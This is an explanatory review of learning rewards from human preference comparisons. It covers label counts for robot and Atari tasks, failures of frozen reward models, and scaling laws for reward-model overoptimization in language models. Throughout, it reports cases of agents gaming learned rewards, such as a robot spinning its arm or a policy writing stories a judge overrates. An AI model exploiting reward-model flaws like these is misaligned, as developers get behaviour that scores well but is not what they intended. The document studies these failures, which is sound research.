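A program that compares clips by the game's score never presses the wrong key, and it notices differences that people miss. In Q*bert, people often failed to notice whether the agent had coloured one block or two in a short clip. This mattered little, because the reward model's totals over 1,000 steps still agreed well with the game's score. Unlike the program, people can also reward progress that the score ignores, as they did in Enduro.

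Ibarz and colleagues also trained agents with human labels, once per game for each of two schedules. These agents did better than those trained with the program's labels in Beamrider, about as well in most games, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, mainly because people rewarded things that the game does not.

If a human label is half as useful as a synthetic one, a robot task that needs 700 synthetic labels needs 1,400 human ones, or roughly an extra hour of work. That is small compared with a hundredfold saving in time. The failures are a bigger concern. In Q*bert, for example, 5,500 human labels were not enough to clear the first level, and the results don't show that more labels would have helped.

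### How many labels control tasks need now

Later researchers found several ways to use fewer labels. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reuses the agent's old experience, which the 2017 algorithms discarded because its rewards became outdated whenever the reward model changed. PEBBLE keeps all of it and recalculates the rewards after each update. The agent also explores for 10,000 steps before anyone gives feedback, and is rewarded for reaching situations unlike those it has already seen, so the first clips show a variety of movements instead of random twitching.

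Lee and colleagues taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, where Christiano's group had used 900. They taught a four-legged robot to wave a leg with 200. They also found that a walking robot could earn the maximum score from a hand-written reward while using only one leg, and they needed 200 comparisons to make it walk on both. The trainers were the researchers themselves, and the evidence is again video, so the two backflip counts give only a rough idea of how much more efficient Lee's method is.

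The measured results are more modest. On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE needed 1,400 synthetic labels to match training on the true reward. Robot arms needed far more. Lee and colleagues used between 2,500 and 10,000 labels for tasks such as opening a window or pressing a button, and 25,000 or 50,000 for opening a drawer and for sweeping an object into a hole. At 750 labels an hour, 50,000 would take a person about 67 hours. (The clips in the arm tasks were only ten steps long, so each label covered less behaviour and was probably quicker to give.)

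By 2025, some of these tasks needed only hundreds of labels. In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) chose pairs of clips in which the agent moved a lot and in clearly different ways, and encouraged the agent to explore places that appeared in preferred clips. On six simulated arm tasks, with 250 or 1,000 synthetic labels each, their agents succeeded 97% of the time on average, compared with 53% for PEBBLE. With 250 labels, they opened a window 90% of the time. The researchers also transferred policies for four tasks from simulation to a real robot arm without further training. The arm closed a door in all 20 attempts and a box in 12 of 20.

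Giving the agent some knowledge of the task at the start also reduces the number of labels it needs. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, started with a rough reward, such as the distance between the robot's hand and the object, and used comparisons only to learn a correction to it. These tasks usually use 5,000 labels over 500,000 steps. When the researchers cut the number of labels to 500, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while agents that started from a rough reward written by a person or a language model stayed at 85% or above. On one task the method reached 100% even when the rough reward was exactly backwards, because the model learned from the comparisons to reverse it.

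*ICPL* (2024) goes further and has a language model write the whole reward function. People only judge the resulting behaviour, and the language model then revises its code. This reduced the number of human queries by a factor of at least 30, although a program again made the judgments in place of a person in the tests that produced this figure. Much of the information that once came from labels now comes from the language model's prior knowledge of the task.

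The lowest counts come from offline training, in which the agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, started with ten labelled pairs of clips. A neural network trained on videos of everyday human activity measured how closely thousands of unlabelled pairs resembled the labelled ones, and the software labelled each pair according to its closest matches. Agents trained this way averaged 92.8 on walking and hopping tasks, compared with 93.6 for agents trained with the true reward. On robot-arm tasks, the success rates were 67.6% and 71.0% respectively. Without the automatic labels, matching the true reward took roughly 50 to 100 labels for walking and hopping and about 1,000 for the arm.

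Luu and colleagues also tested a real robot arm with labels from a person. Five comparisons were enough for it to lift a banana in eight of ten attempts, and ten were enough for it to open a drawer in seven of ten. But for each task, the robot also had 50 recordings of a person controlling it, about half of them successful. The comparisons mainly had to help it tell the good recordings from the bad ones, which is much easier than discovering how to do the task.

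Extra labels soon add little in this setting. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of synthetic labels on a simulated hammering task. Performance rose from 50 with 10 labels to 76 with 20, then barely changed between 30 labels (79) and 100 (80). The paper also reports one of the larger recent tests with real people, in which fifteen experienced players each made 50 comparisons on each of five Atari games. That is 750 comparisons per game, or about an hour of work in total at the 2018 rate. The agents scored 17.8 in Pong, 257 in Breakout and 13,535 in Q*bert. The Breakout score is far above what the earlier experiments achieved with thousands of human labels, but an offline agent's score also depends on how good the recorded play was.

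Simulated arm tasks like those in these studies therefore probably need a few hundred to a thousand labels if the agent has to explore for itself, and perhaps 10 to 100 if it has good recordings and some help from a pretrained model. Harder tasks can still need many more.

These estimates assume labels without mistakes, and some of the efficient methods handle errors badly. Cao and colleagues tested a button-pressing task in which a program compared the pairs. When 10% of its answers were wrong, the success rate of a standard method fell to 16%, and when 15% were wrong, to about 2%. When training started from a rough hand-written reward, the rates were 99% and 46% respectively. Ni and colleagues also saw performance drop sharply with 10% wrong labels, which is about the highest error rate that Ibarz and colleagues found among their annotators.

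Tests with people are still too small to settle how much this matters. Cao and colleagues had five volunteers give 400 labels on a window-opening task, and the agent with a rough reward learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE. But the volunteers could see each clip's total reward for reference, which people would not have on a task without a score.

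## What happens when the reward model is frozen

In the Atari experiments, new comparisons kept arriving until the end of training. It would be simpler to collect all the labels first, train the reward model once, and then let the agent learn from it for as long as necessary. The reward model would then be frozen, meaning that it gets no new labels while an agent trains on it. Nobody would have to be on hand during training, and other researchers could reuse the model for their own agents. Christiano et al. and Ibarz et al. each tested a version of this plan, and in both studies some agents learned to earn predicted reward without playing well.

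### Pong without new labels

Christiano and colleagues normally collected 500 comparisons of an untrained agent's behavior and spread the other 5,000 over the rest of training. In one variant, they collected every label at the beginning. They used about the same number of labels, all supplied by a program, and did three runs of each game.

The agents performed poorly. In Pong, they sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so rallies repeated the same sequence of shots endlessly. An agent that does this finishes level with its opponent, which is much better than random play but far short of the 20-point margin that agents reached with labels throughout training.

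The early clips probably account for this. A random player misses nearly every ball and hardly ever scores, so the clips show many lost points and very few won. A reward model can learn from them that missing the ball is bad, but it has little evidence that scoring is good. Christiano and colleagues attribute the failure more generally to distribution shift. A model trained on early labels captures only part of the true reward, and an agent that maximises this part can behave bizarrely.

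### A finished reward model and a new agent

Ibarz and colleagues tested frozen reward models under more favorable conditions. For each of nine games, they took the reward model from the most successful run with the full schedule of 6,800 labels, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This model had learned from clips of every stage of the original agent's training, including its best play. The new agent also had the finished model from the first step, while the original agent learned from one that was still improving.

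Even so, the new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with new labels throughout. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward climbed during training while the game score fell sharply. This happened because the agents had found behaviour that earned a high predicted reward without earning a high game score. The researchers report no such collapse in the other six games.

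Human error is unlikely to be the main cause, since most of the labels in the study were synthetic. Ibarz and colleagues suggest that timing was part of the problem. The predicted and true rewards agreed better when added up over 1,000 steps than over 25. The model therefore predicted the exact timing of rewards less accurately than their total over a long stretch, and an agent can sometimes exploit these timing errors.

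Suppose a player earns points for picking up a key. Clips of the pickup often also show the player approaching the key, so the reward model may assign some of the reward to the approach. This does no harm in ordinary play, where the player approaches the key once and takes it. But an agent could step towards the key and back for the rest of the game, collecting the reward for each approach without ever earning the points.

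The many ties in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye may also have left those two reward models with few examples of what separates good play from bad.

The 2017 Atari reward model was trained on almost nothing but bad play, so its failure could have been due to poor data. The 2018 models were trained on a successful agent's whole history, and three of the nine still failed. But the published curves for those three games show only one run each, too few to estimate how often a frozen model would fail in similar games.

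### Why training finds the errors

No reward model is accurate everywhere, and reinforcement learning can turn a modest error in the model into a large loss of performance for the agent.

1. As the policy changes, distribution shift takes the agent into situations that appear in few of the labelled clips or none.
2. The reward model still produces a score for each new situation. Some of these scores are too high and others too low, and if the model is frozen, no new label will correct them.
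3. The training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more common and low-scoring behaviour rarer. The agent therefore tends to repeat behaviour that the model overrates and drop behaviour that it underrates.

Choosing the behaviour with the highest predicted reward favours overestimates, so the model's errors don't cancel out, even if overestimates and underestimates are equally common. If 100 behaviours are all worth exactly 0, and the reward model's errors are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest predicted reward will be about 2.5, all of it error. With 10,000 behaviours it will be about 3.9, because a more thorough search finds larger errors.

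Chance matters most where there is little data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the same problem in a simpler setting, where an algorithm chooses the best of several options from past results. If a poor option has only a few results, luck can make it look best, even when a better option has many.

### A worked example

Suppose a robot has to clear a table and can do one of four things. People have judged 1,000 clips of its behaviour in 500 comparisons. The numbers are invented.

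| Behaviour | True value | Clips judged | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries plates to the sink one at a time | 6 | 600 | 5.9 |
| Carries a stack of plates to the sink | 8 | 20 | 6.5 |
| Pushes plates around the table | 1 | 380 | 1.2 |
| Sweeps plates onto the floor | −10 | 0 | 9.0 |

Nobody has judged a clip of the robot sweeping, because it has never done so. In the clips people preferred, the table was usually emptier at the end, so the network has learned to reward an emptying table. Sweeping empties the table fastest, so it gets the highest score.

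This reward model is good by the usual standard, since its predictions are off by an average of only 0.17 over the 1,000 judged clips. But a robot trained on it will sooner or later try sweeping, find that nothing else earns as much predicted reward, and do it all the time. The model is then off by 19 on everything the robot does. If the model is frozen, this error is never corrected, and more training will only make the robot sweep more efficiently.

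If people are still comparing clips, they soon see plates hitting the floor. Suppose they compare sweeping with carrying ten times and prefer carrying every time, and the predicted reward for sweeping falls from 9.0 to −4.0 while, for simplicity, the other predictions stay the same. That prediction is still 6 points too high, but the error no longer matters because sweeping now has the lowest predicted reward of the four.

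The agent next turns to carrying a stack of plates, which has the highest remaining predicted reward at 6.5. People have judged only 20 clips of this, so the prediction could easily have been wrong too. As the robot carries plates more often, people compare more clips of it. They favour these clips, and the predicted reward rises to 7.7. The agent has found the best of the four behaviours, although the reward model is still wrong about sweeping.

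New labels correct overrated behaviours more easily than underrated ones, because the agent favours behaviours with high scores and people then see them. An underrated behaviour can go unseen unless the agent happens to explore it. Suppose the model had originally given stacking a score of 5.5 instead of 6.5. After people had corrected the score for sweeping, the agent would have settled on carrying plates one at a time, with a score of 5.9. It would rarely have carried a stack, so people would have seen few clips of stacking and might never have raised its score.

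### Why a new agent can fail with the same reward model

Ibarz and colleagues took their frozen reward models from runs in which an agent had learned to play well, yet these models were not good enough to train another agent.

The original agent only needed a reward model that was right about the situations it encountered, and the labels came from those situations. When it found an exploit, new labels could remove the reward for it, and the agent stopped using it. A new agent starts with different random actions and makes its discoveries in a different order, so it can reach situations that the original agent never visited and where nobody has checked the reward model.

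McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They trained an agent and a reward model together, froze the reward model, and used it to train new agents from scratch. One of their tests used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that has to run forwards. They kept the number of comparisons the same but varied how long the original agent trained between batches of labels, for a total of up to 8 million steps. For each setting, they trained ten reward models, then used each model to train five new agents.

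When the original agents trained for longer, they ran better, but new agents trained with the resulting reward models ran worse. When the original agent trained for 8 million steps, nearly all of its labelled clips showed good running, whereas with 1 million steps they ranged from bad to good. A new agent starts out flailing, and McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that a reward model trained mostly on good running gives it little useful guidance on how to improve. They didn't see a significant effect of the same kind in a simpler environment.

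That simpler environment has two rooms joined by a small doorway, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The original agents stayed there most of the time, so few of the clips showed the outer room. With so little data on the outer room, the network sometimes predicted a very high reward for some spot there. A new agent that found such a spot would go there and stay. Some of the new agents did much better than the original ones, but almost as many earned close to nothing.

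When the researchers averaged the predictions of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original one. The networks agreed where they had data, while their false peaks in the outer room tended to be in different places and largely averaged out. The original agents did equally well with one network or five, so the difference couldn't be seen in their performance. McKinney and colleagues therefore recommend testing reward models by training new agents on them. They also argue that a model that fails this test is only a useful aid for training one particular agent, not a learned reward function.

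A frozen model doesn't always fail. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) describes a similar test on two simulated walking robots. On the two-legged robot, agents trained on a frozen model usually did slightly worse than agents trained alongside the model. On the four-legged robot, agents trained on a frozen standard reward model did worse, equally well or better, depending on the number of labels. With a reward model designed to account for how the environment responds to actions, agents trained on the frozen version did better for some numbers of labels.

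Those tasks are fairly simple, and so is HalfCheetah, where the true reward is close to a weighted sum of the robot's measurements. McKinney and colleagues caution that the Atari failures may have a different cause. All of these robot experiments used synthetic labels. Reusing a frozen reward model seems risky, but the evidence doesn't show how large the risk is on a new task.

### Accurate predictions and poor agents

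A frozen reward model can fail badly even when it was trained on many labels and predicts new comparisons well, as Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained reward models on 52,326 synthetic comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks: moving an arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They then trained agents on the frozen models.

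| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, the failure came from the reward model, not the training algorithm. The agent folded its arm and spun very fast, which earned an average predicted reward of 45. An agent that was trained on the true reward and usually reached the target earned only 3.4 from the same reward model.

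In the comparisons, joints happened to move slightly faster in good runs than in bad ones, so the reward model learned to give speed a small positive weight. This hardly affected its predictions at the speeds in the training data. But the agent could spin much faster than anything in the data, and at those speeds even a small weight produces a large reward.

The feeding robot exploited a similar gap. In nearly all the recorded runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it further back almost always brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, and the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head and even behind it.

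A reward model that predicts better than another on the recorded behaviour can predict worse elsewhere. Tien and colleagues measured how far a large and a small reward model were from the true reward, with 0 being a perfect match. The large model was slightly closer on the recorded behaviour (0.21 against 0.23) but further away on the behaviour of agents trained with the models (0.71 against 0.60).

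Some simple algebra shows why average accuracy is not enough. Let $r$ be the true reward and $\hat{r}$ the predicted one. Let $a^*$ be the best behaviour and $\hat{a}$ the one with the highest predicted reward, which is the one the agent ends up choosing. Since $\hat{r}(\hat{a})$ is at least as large as $\hat{r}(a^*)$, the agent's loss from choosing $\hat{a}$ has an upper limit:

$$r(a^*) - r(\hat{a}) \;\le\; \big[r(a^*) - \hat{r}(a^*)\big] + \big[\hat{r}(\hat{a}) - r(\hat{a})\big]$$

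The right-hand side is the amount by which the model underrates the best behaviour plus the amount by which it overrates the chosen one. In the table-clearing example these are 1.5 and 19, so the loss can be at most 20.5, and it is actually 18. Each amount is an error on a single behaviour, not an average over the training data, so to guarantee a good choice a developer would need to limit the error on every behaviour the agent might choose. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) therefore bounds the loss by the largest error over all available actions.

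A reward model can have a small average error and still be very wrong about some behaviours. If a behaviour makes up 0.1% of the training data, an error of 10 on it adds only 0.01 to the average. If the behaviour doesn't appear in the data, the average places no limit on the model's error on it.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a formal version of this for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. They fit the reward with the Bradley–Terry model and measure the error in the predicted reward gap between the two options in each labelled pair. With high probability, the average squared error stays below a limit proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, so ten times as many labels reduce the limit to a tenth.

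That guarantee doesn't extend to a policy that chooses the option with the highest predicted reward. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with only four options in which this policy falls short of the best option by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons above one. They designed the case to make the method fail, so it shows that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

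In the same case, a more cautious policy approaches the best option as the number of comparisons grows. It subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each option's predicted reward before choosing, and the allowance is larger for options that the data cover poorly. With this policy, the robot in the table-clearing example would probably reject sweeping and carry plates one at a time, losing 2 points instead of 18. But it would also be unlikely to try carrying a stack, because people had judged only 20 clips of that.

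Zhu and colleagues note that several offline reinforcement learning algorithms apply this kind of caution. This may help explain why agents that learn only from recordings can manage with a small, fixed set of labels.

### How new labels repair an exploit

Online feedback, meaning new comparisons of the agent's current behaviour, works against exploits because an agent benefits from an exploit only by repeating it. The more often the agent uses an exploit, the more clips of it the software sends for comparison. People mark those clips as worse, and the predicted reward for the exploit falls. In Pong, an agent that has learned to return the ball will occasionally win a point by accident, and people who see the clip can mark it as better than another endless rally.

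This correction is faster when an exploit takes up more of the agent's play. In the full schedule of Ibarz and colleagues, labelling falls during training from about 50 comparisons per 100,000 steps to about 5, so towards the end people or the program see about ten randomly chosen clips per 100,000 steps. An exploit that fills a fifth of the agent's play will appear in about two of those ten clips, while one that fills 1% will appear only about once every million steps.

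The agent can also gain reward from an exploit before anyone labels it. Even with online feedback, Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the game score drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when some labels were wrong. This makes sense because even their online method holds the reward model fixed for 100,000 steps at a time. When people supplied the labels, new ones arrived only about every six hours, or roughly every 1.2 million steps. The researchers found persistent exploits only when the reward model was frozen, and concluded that online feedback effectively prevented them in Atari games.

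*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research agenda, makes the same argument for online feedback but also points out its main weakness, which is that people can respond only to what has already happened. An agent in a simulator can break any number of plates before someone corrects it, but a real robot could injure someone the first time it tries an exploit.

New comparisons can also repair other kinds of learned model. A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will respond to an action. Agents that train inside one can exploit its mistakes, for example by walking through a solid wall that the model wrongly predicts they can pass through. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) started with world models that predicted 87.6% of moves correctly in 10-by-10 mazes, and raised this to 97.2% with 1,600 synthetic comparisons, concentrated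 where the model was least certain. They measured prediction accuracy, but not whether agents stopped exploiting the errors.

Tien and colleagues got less encouraging results in a preliminary test. They repeatedly took ten runs from the latest policy, had a program compare them with each other and with the older runs, and updated both the reward model and the policy. After 50 repetitions, the reward model still predicted comparisons very accurately, but the policy still performed poorly.

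One possible reason is that all the old comparisons stayed in the training data and diluted the new ones. Christiano and colleagues guarded against this in their Atari experiments by training the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels. But Ibarz and colleagues kept every label and still found no lasting exploits, so dilution probably isn't the whole explanation.

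## How overoptimization grows in language models

Overoptimization is training past the point where a higher reward-model score still means better behaviour. Unlike an Atari game, a chatbot has no true score that shows when this has happened, so the only direct way to find out is to have people judge the chatbot repeatedly as it trains. In 2022 this was too expensive to do carefully, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of people to measure overoptimization.

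### The gold-model method

The stand-in for people was a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights), which OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT. Gao and colleagues called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. The experiment had four steps:

1. A fine-tuned language model wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts.
2. The gold model scored both responses, and the software marked the one with the higher score as better. This produced 100,000 synthetic labels. The researchers kept 10,000 of them for testing.
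3. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on the labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters and learned only which response had won, as they would from human comparisons.
4. They froze a proxy, optimized responses against it, and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score along the way.

The researchers optimized against the proxy in two ways. The first was ordinary reinforcement learning, with the proxy's score as the reward. The second was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n makes the search more thorough.

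One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows some of the answers that a proxy with 12 million parameters selected.

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

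The proxy picked the right answer from ten responses, but the set of 100 included a wrong answer that it badly overrated. Results for a single prompt are erratic, and a smooth pattern appears only in the average over many prompts. The gold model's scores are treated as the truth in the experiment, but it also makes mistakes, such as scoring the pothole above the sponge.

### Two formulas for the rise and fall

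On average, the proxy score kept rising as optimization continued, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold score with two short formulas that both use $d$, the square root of the KL distance between the optimized policy and the initial policy. The square root is convenient because doubling a small change to a policy makes the KL distance about four times as large, so $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the change.

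For best-of-n sampling, the average gold score is

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it is

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The starting policy has a score of 0, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold model's scores. The constant $\alpha$ describes the initial gain, and $\beta$ describes how strongly further optimization reduces it. Both depend on the proxy and the method, so the researchers had to estimate them separately for each.

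The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had results only up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000. This was a demanding test, as the KL distance, which for this method is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, rises from about 5.9 to 10.0 over that range. The reinforcement learning formula has less support. The researchers chose it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse, and it can't be exactly right near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

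The reinforcement learning formula also shows where training should stop. The slope of the curve is $\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta$, and at the peak the slope is zero, so

$$\ln d = \frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1, \qquad d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

Putting this value of $\ln d$ back into the formula gives the gold score at the peak:

$$R_{\text{peak}} = d_{\text{peak}}\left(\alpha - \beta\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right)\right) = \beta \, d_{\text{peak}}$$

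For illustration, suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.3. The peak is then at $e^{2.33}$, or about 10.3, and the gold score there is 0.3 × 10.3, or about 3.1.

| $d$ | KL distance | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 |
| 15 | 225 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 784 | 0.0 |

By $d$ = 28, the policy is no better than before training. A developer who looked only at the proxy score would notice nothing wrong, because that score would have risen throughout.

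A small change in $\beta$ moves the peak far. If $\beta$ is 0.25 instead of 0.3, the peak is at about 20 and the gold score there is 5.0. In the reinforcement learning experiments, $\alpha$ was about the same for every proxy, but $\beta$ was smaller for larger ones. Policies could therefore safely train for longer against a larger proxy, and they ended up better.

Gao and colleagues linked the two constants to different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus random noise, and that the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. A response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy will score, on average, 1 point above average on the gold score. Noise of this kind makes the gain in the gold score smaller, which lowers $\alpha$, but it can't make the gold score fall. The researchers attributed the fall mainly to distribution shift. For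 example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. This is their interpretation, and they didn't test the two effects separately.

KL distance was a poor way to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n sampling did for the same improvement, and moved it further before the gold score fell. When the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

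### How the number of labels changes the peak

Proxies of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that number, more labels led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization.

The small proxies might have needed more training steps, so Gao and colleagues tested whether repeating labels would help. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 labels reduced the loss to 0.686, and four passes reduced it to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different labels, which takes the same number of steps as four passes through 2,000, reduced it to 0.655. The extra labels also raised the gold score substantially, but the extra passes didn't change it.

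The threshold of 2,000 is not a general rule. The simulated robots of Christiano and colleagues learned to walk and hop from 700 comparisons, and newer language models also seem to learn from fewer than 2,000. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of labels from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they tried values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold score. This peak rose steadily over the whole range of labels, roughly linearly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of labels.

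The 2022 experiments had not produced a clean formula for the effect of labels. Aouad and colleagues derived theirs from a simple selection problem:

1. Suppose the true values of possible responses are independent and follow a normal distribution. The best of $m$ responses is then, on average, at most $\sqrt{2 \ln m}$ standard deviations above the mean.
2. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses and provide no information about any others. If only a share $p$ of responses suits a given prompt, about $2pM$ of the compared ones are useful for it.
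3. No training method can therefore gain more than about $\sqrt{2 \ln(1 + 2pM)}$ standard deviations from those labels.
4. A policy that stays within a KL distance of $K$ can gain at most $\sqrt{2K}$, however many labels there are.

The number of labels and the policy's KL distance from its starting point each limit the possible gain, and the lower limit applies. If the reward model was trained on few labels, the policy soon reaches the limit set by the labels, and moving further then adds risk with no possible gain. One proposal is to let the permitted KL distance grow with the logarithm of the number of labels.

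The formula implies that each tenfold increase in labels improves the peak a little less than the one before. Going from 6,000 labels to 60,000 improves it about 88% as much as going from 600 to 6,000, but takes ten times as many additional labels.

The derivation treats the value of each response as independent, while a real reward model generalises from one response to similar ones, which is most of what makes it useful. The resulting formula still fitted the results well, explaining 99.2% of the variation in the peaks for the smallest proxy, compared with 57% for a formula in which the peak rises in proportion to the number of labels. A formula using $\ln M$ without the square root explained 99.0%, and the square root fitted clearly better only for the larger proxies. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. But all the labels came from the gold model,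 and Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy instead of training one, so the formula still needs testing with human labels and with reinforcement learning.

### What a KL penalty does

To keep the policy close to its starting point, developers often subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL distance. Gao and colleagues trained policies with penalties of different strengths. At any given KL distance, policies trained with a penalty reached higher proxy scores but not measurably higher gold scores. The penalty affected the gold score only by making the policy settle at a shorter distance, much like stopping training early. The researchers therefore left it out of their other reinforcement learning experiments.

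They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Their algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), also limits how much the policy can change in each update, which slowed the policy's movement away from its starting point. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty did, and they couldn't explain why.

Some newer results are more favourable to KL penalties. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a KL penalty worked reasonably well on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, whereas training without any restraint usually improved the policy only modestly. Penalising steep gradients instead worked even better, especially when the reward model was weak. The KL finding doesn't necessarily contradict the 2022 result, since a penalty that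 acts like early stopping would also help a policy that would otherwise train for too long.

### A test with human comparisons

No human judged the responses in the gold-model experiments, so the results might have applied only to reward models that learn from other models. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) ran a check with human comparisons at Anthropic, reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their data into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each, then trained a policy against the first model and used the second only to score the results. Both scores should have risen together if the policy was really improving, but the second should have lagged behind if the policy was exploiting quirks of the first model.

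The two scores agreed closely early in training. In one set of runs they began to diverge after about 150,000 training samples, with the higher score coming from the model that the policy was training against. The scores eventually diverged at every model size the researchers tested, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, but larger reward models were more robust.

Bai and colleagues cautioned that the test is not conclusive, because both reward models can have the same weaknesses. They are trained on the same kind of data, so both may overrate the same bad response, and the gap between their scores would not show it. The test therefore probably understates the problem. A gap also doesn't prove that the policy has become worse, since both scores can still be rising at different rates. But the test needs no gold model or extra labels, and a developer can run it on any set of human comparisons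 large enough to split.

### What newer models show

Many recent reward models are language models that read two responses and write a verdict, sometimes after reasoning in writing. Policies can overoptimize against these too. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied them in creative writing. The gold model had 32 billion parameters and had learned from readers' votes on stories posted to Reddit. The researchers trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on its labels for pairs of stories. A policy then kept writing new pairs of stories, and a frozen judge chose the better story in each pair.

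In one run, the policy and the judge each had 4 billion parameters, and the judge reasoned before answering. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating by this judge rose from 1,808 to 1,971, while its rating by the gold model fell from 803 to 501. The two scales are separate, so only the directions are comparable. The judge received no new labels, and rating new stories throughout the run did not prevent the decline.

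The reward model that best predicted known labels wasn't always the best one to train a policy against, as in the robot experiments of Tien and colleagues. One reward model agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of pairs after 250 training steps and on 82.3% after 300, but training against the 250-step version produced the better policy.

Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on known pairs at every size, but policies trained by judges that answered immediately reached higher gold ratings in seven of eight comparisons. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found instead that policies trained by reasoning judges reached higher gold scores. With judges of 1.7 billion parameters, the gold score peaked higher and fell less when the judge reasoned, and collapsed when it did not.

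The choice of gold model may explain the disagreement. Raychev and colleagues used a gold model that answers immediately, and they suggest it may share preferences with judges of the same type. The other study used gpt-oss-120b, which reasons. When Raychev and colleagues had a different language model compare stories from two of their pairs of policies, it preferred the policy trained by the immediate judge in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. It therefore isn't clear which kind of judge is more robust, and the answer an experiment gives can depend on its gold model.

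The effect of the policy's size is also less settled than it seemed in 2022. Gao and colleagues tried policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and both peaked at almost the same KL distance. Trained against Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end of training. Larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner. But these peaks are measured in training steps, and a larger policy might simply move further from its starting point in each step.

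A policy that stays too close to its starting point can also perform worse. Raychev and colleagues varied how strongly training held the policy to its starting point, and the least constrained policies did best over the length of training they studied. The peak gold rating was 1,122 with the weakest setting and about 380 with the strongest.

Overoptimization can also occur without a reward model trained on comparisons. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from grading medical answers against written criteria. The gold score on a harder set of medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score used for training kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

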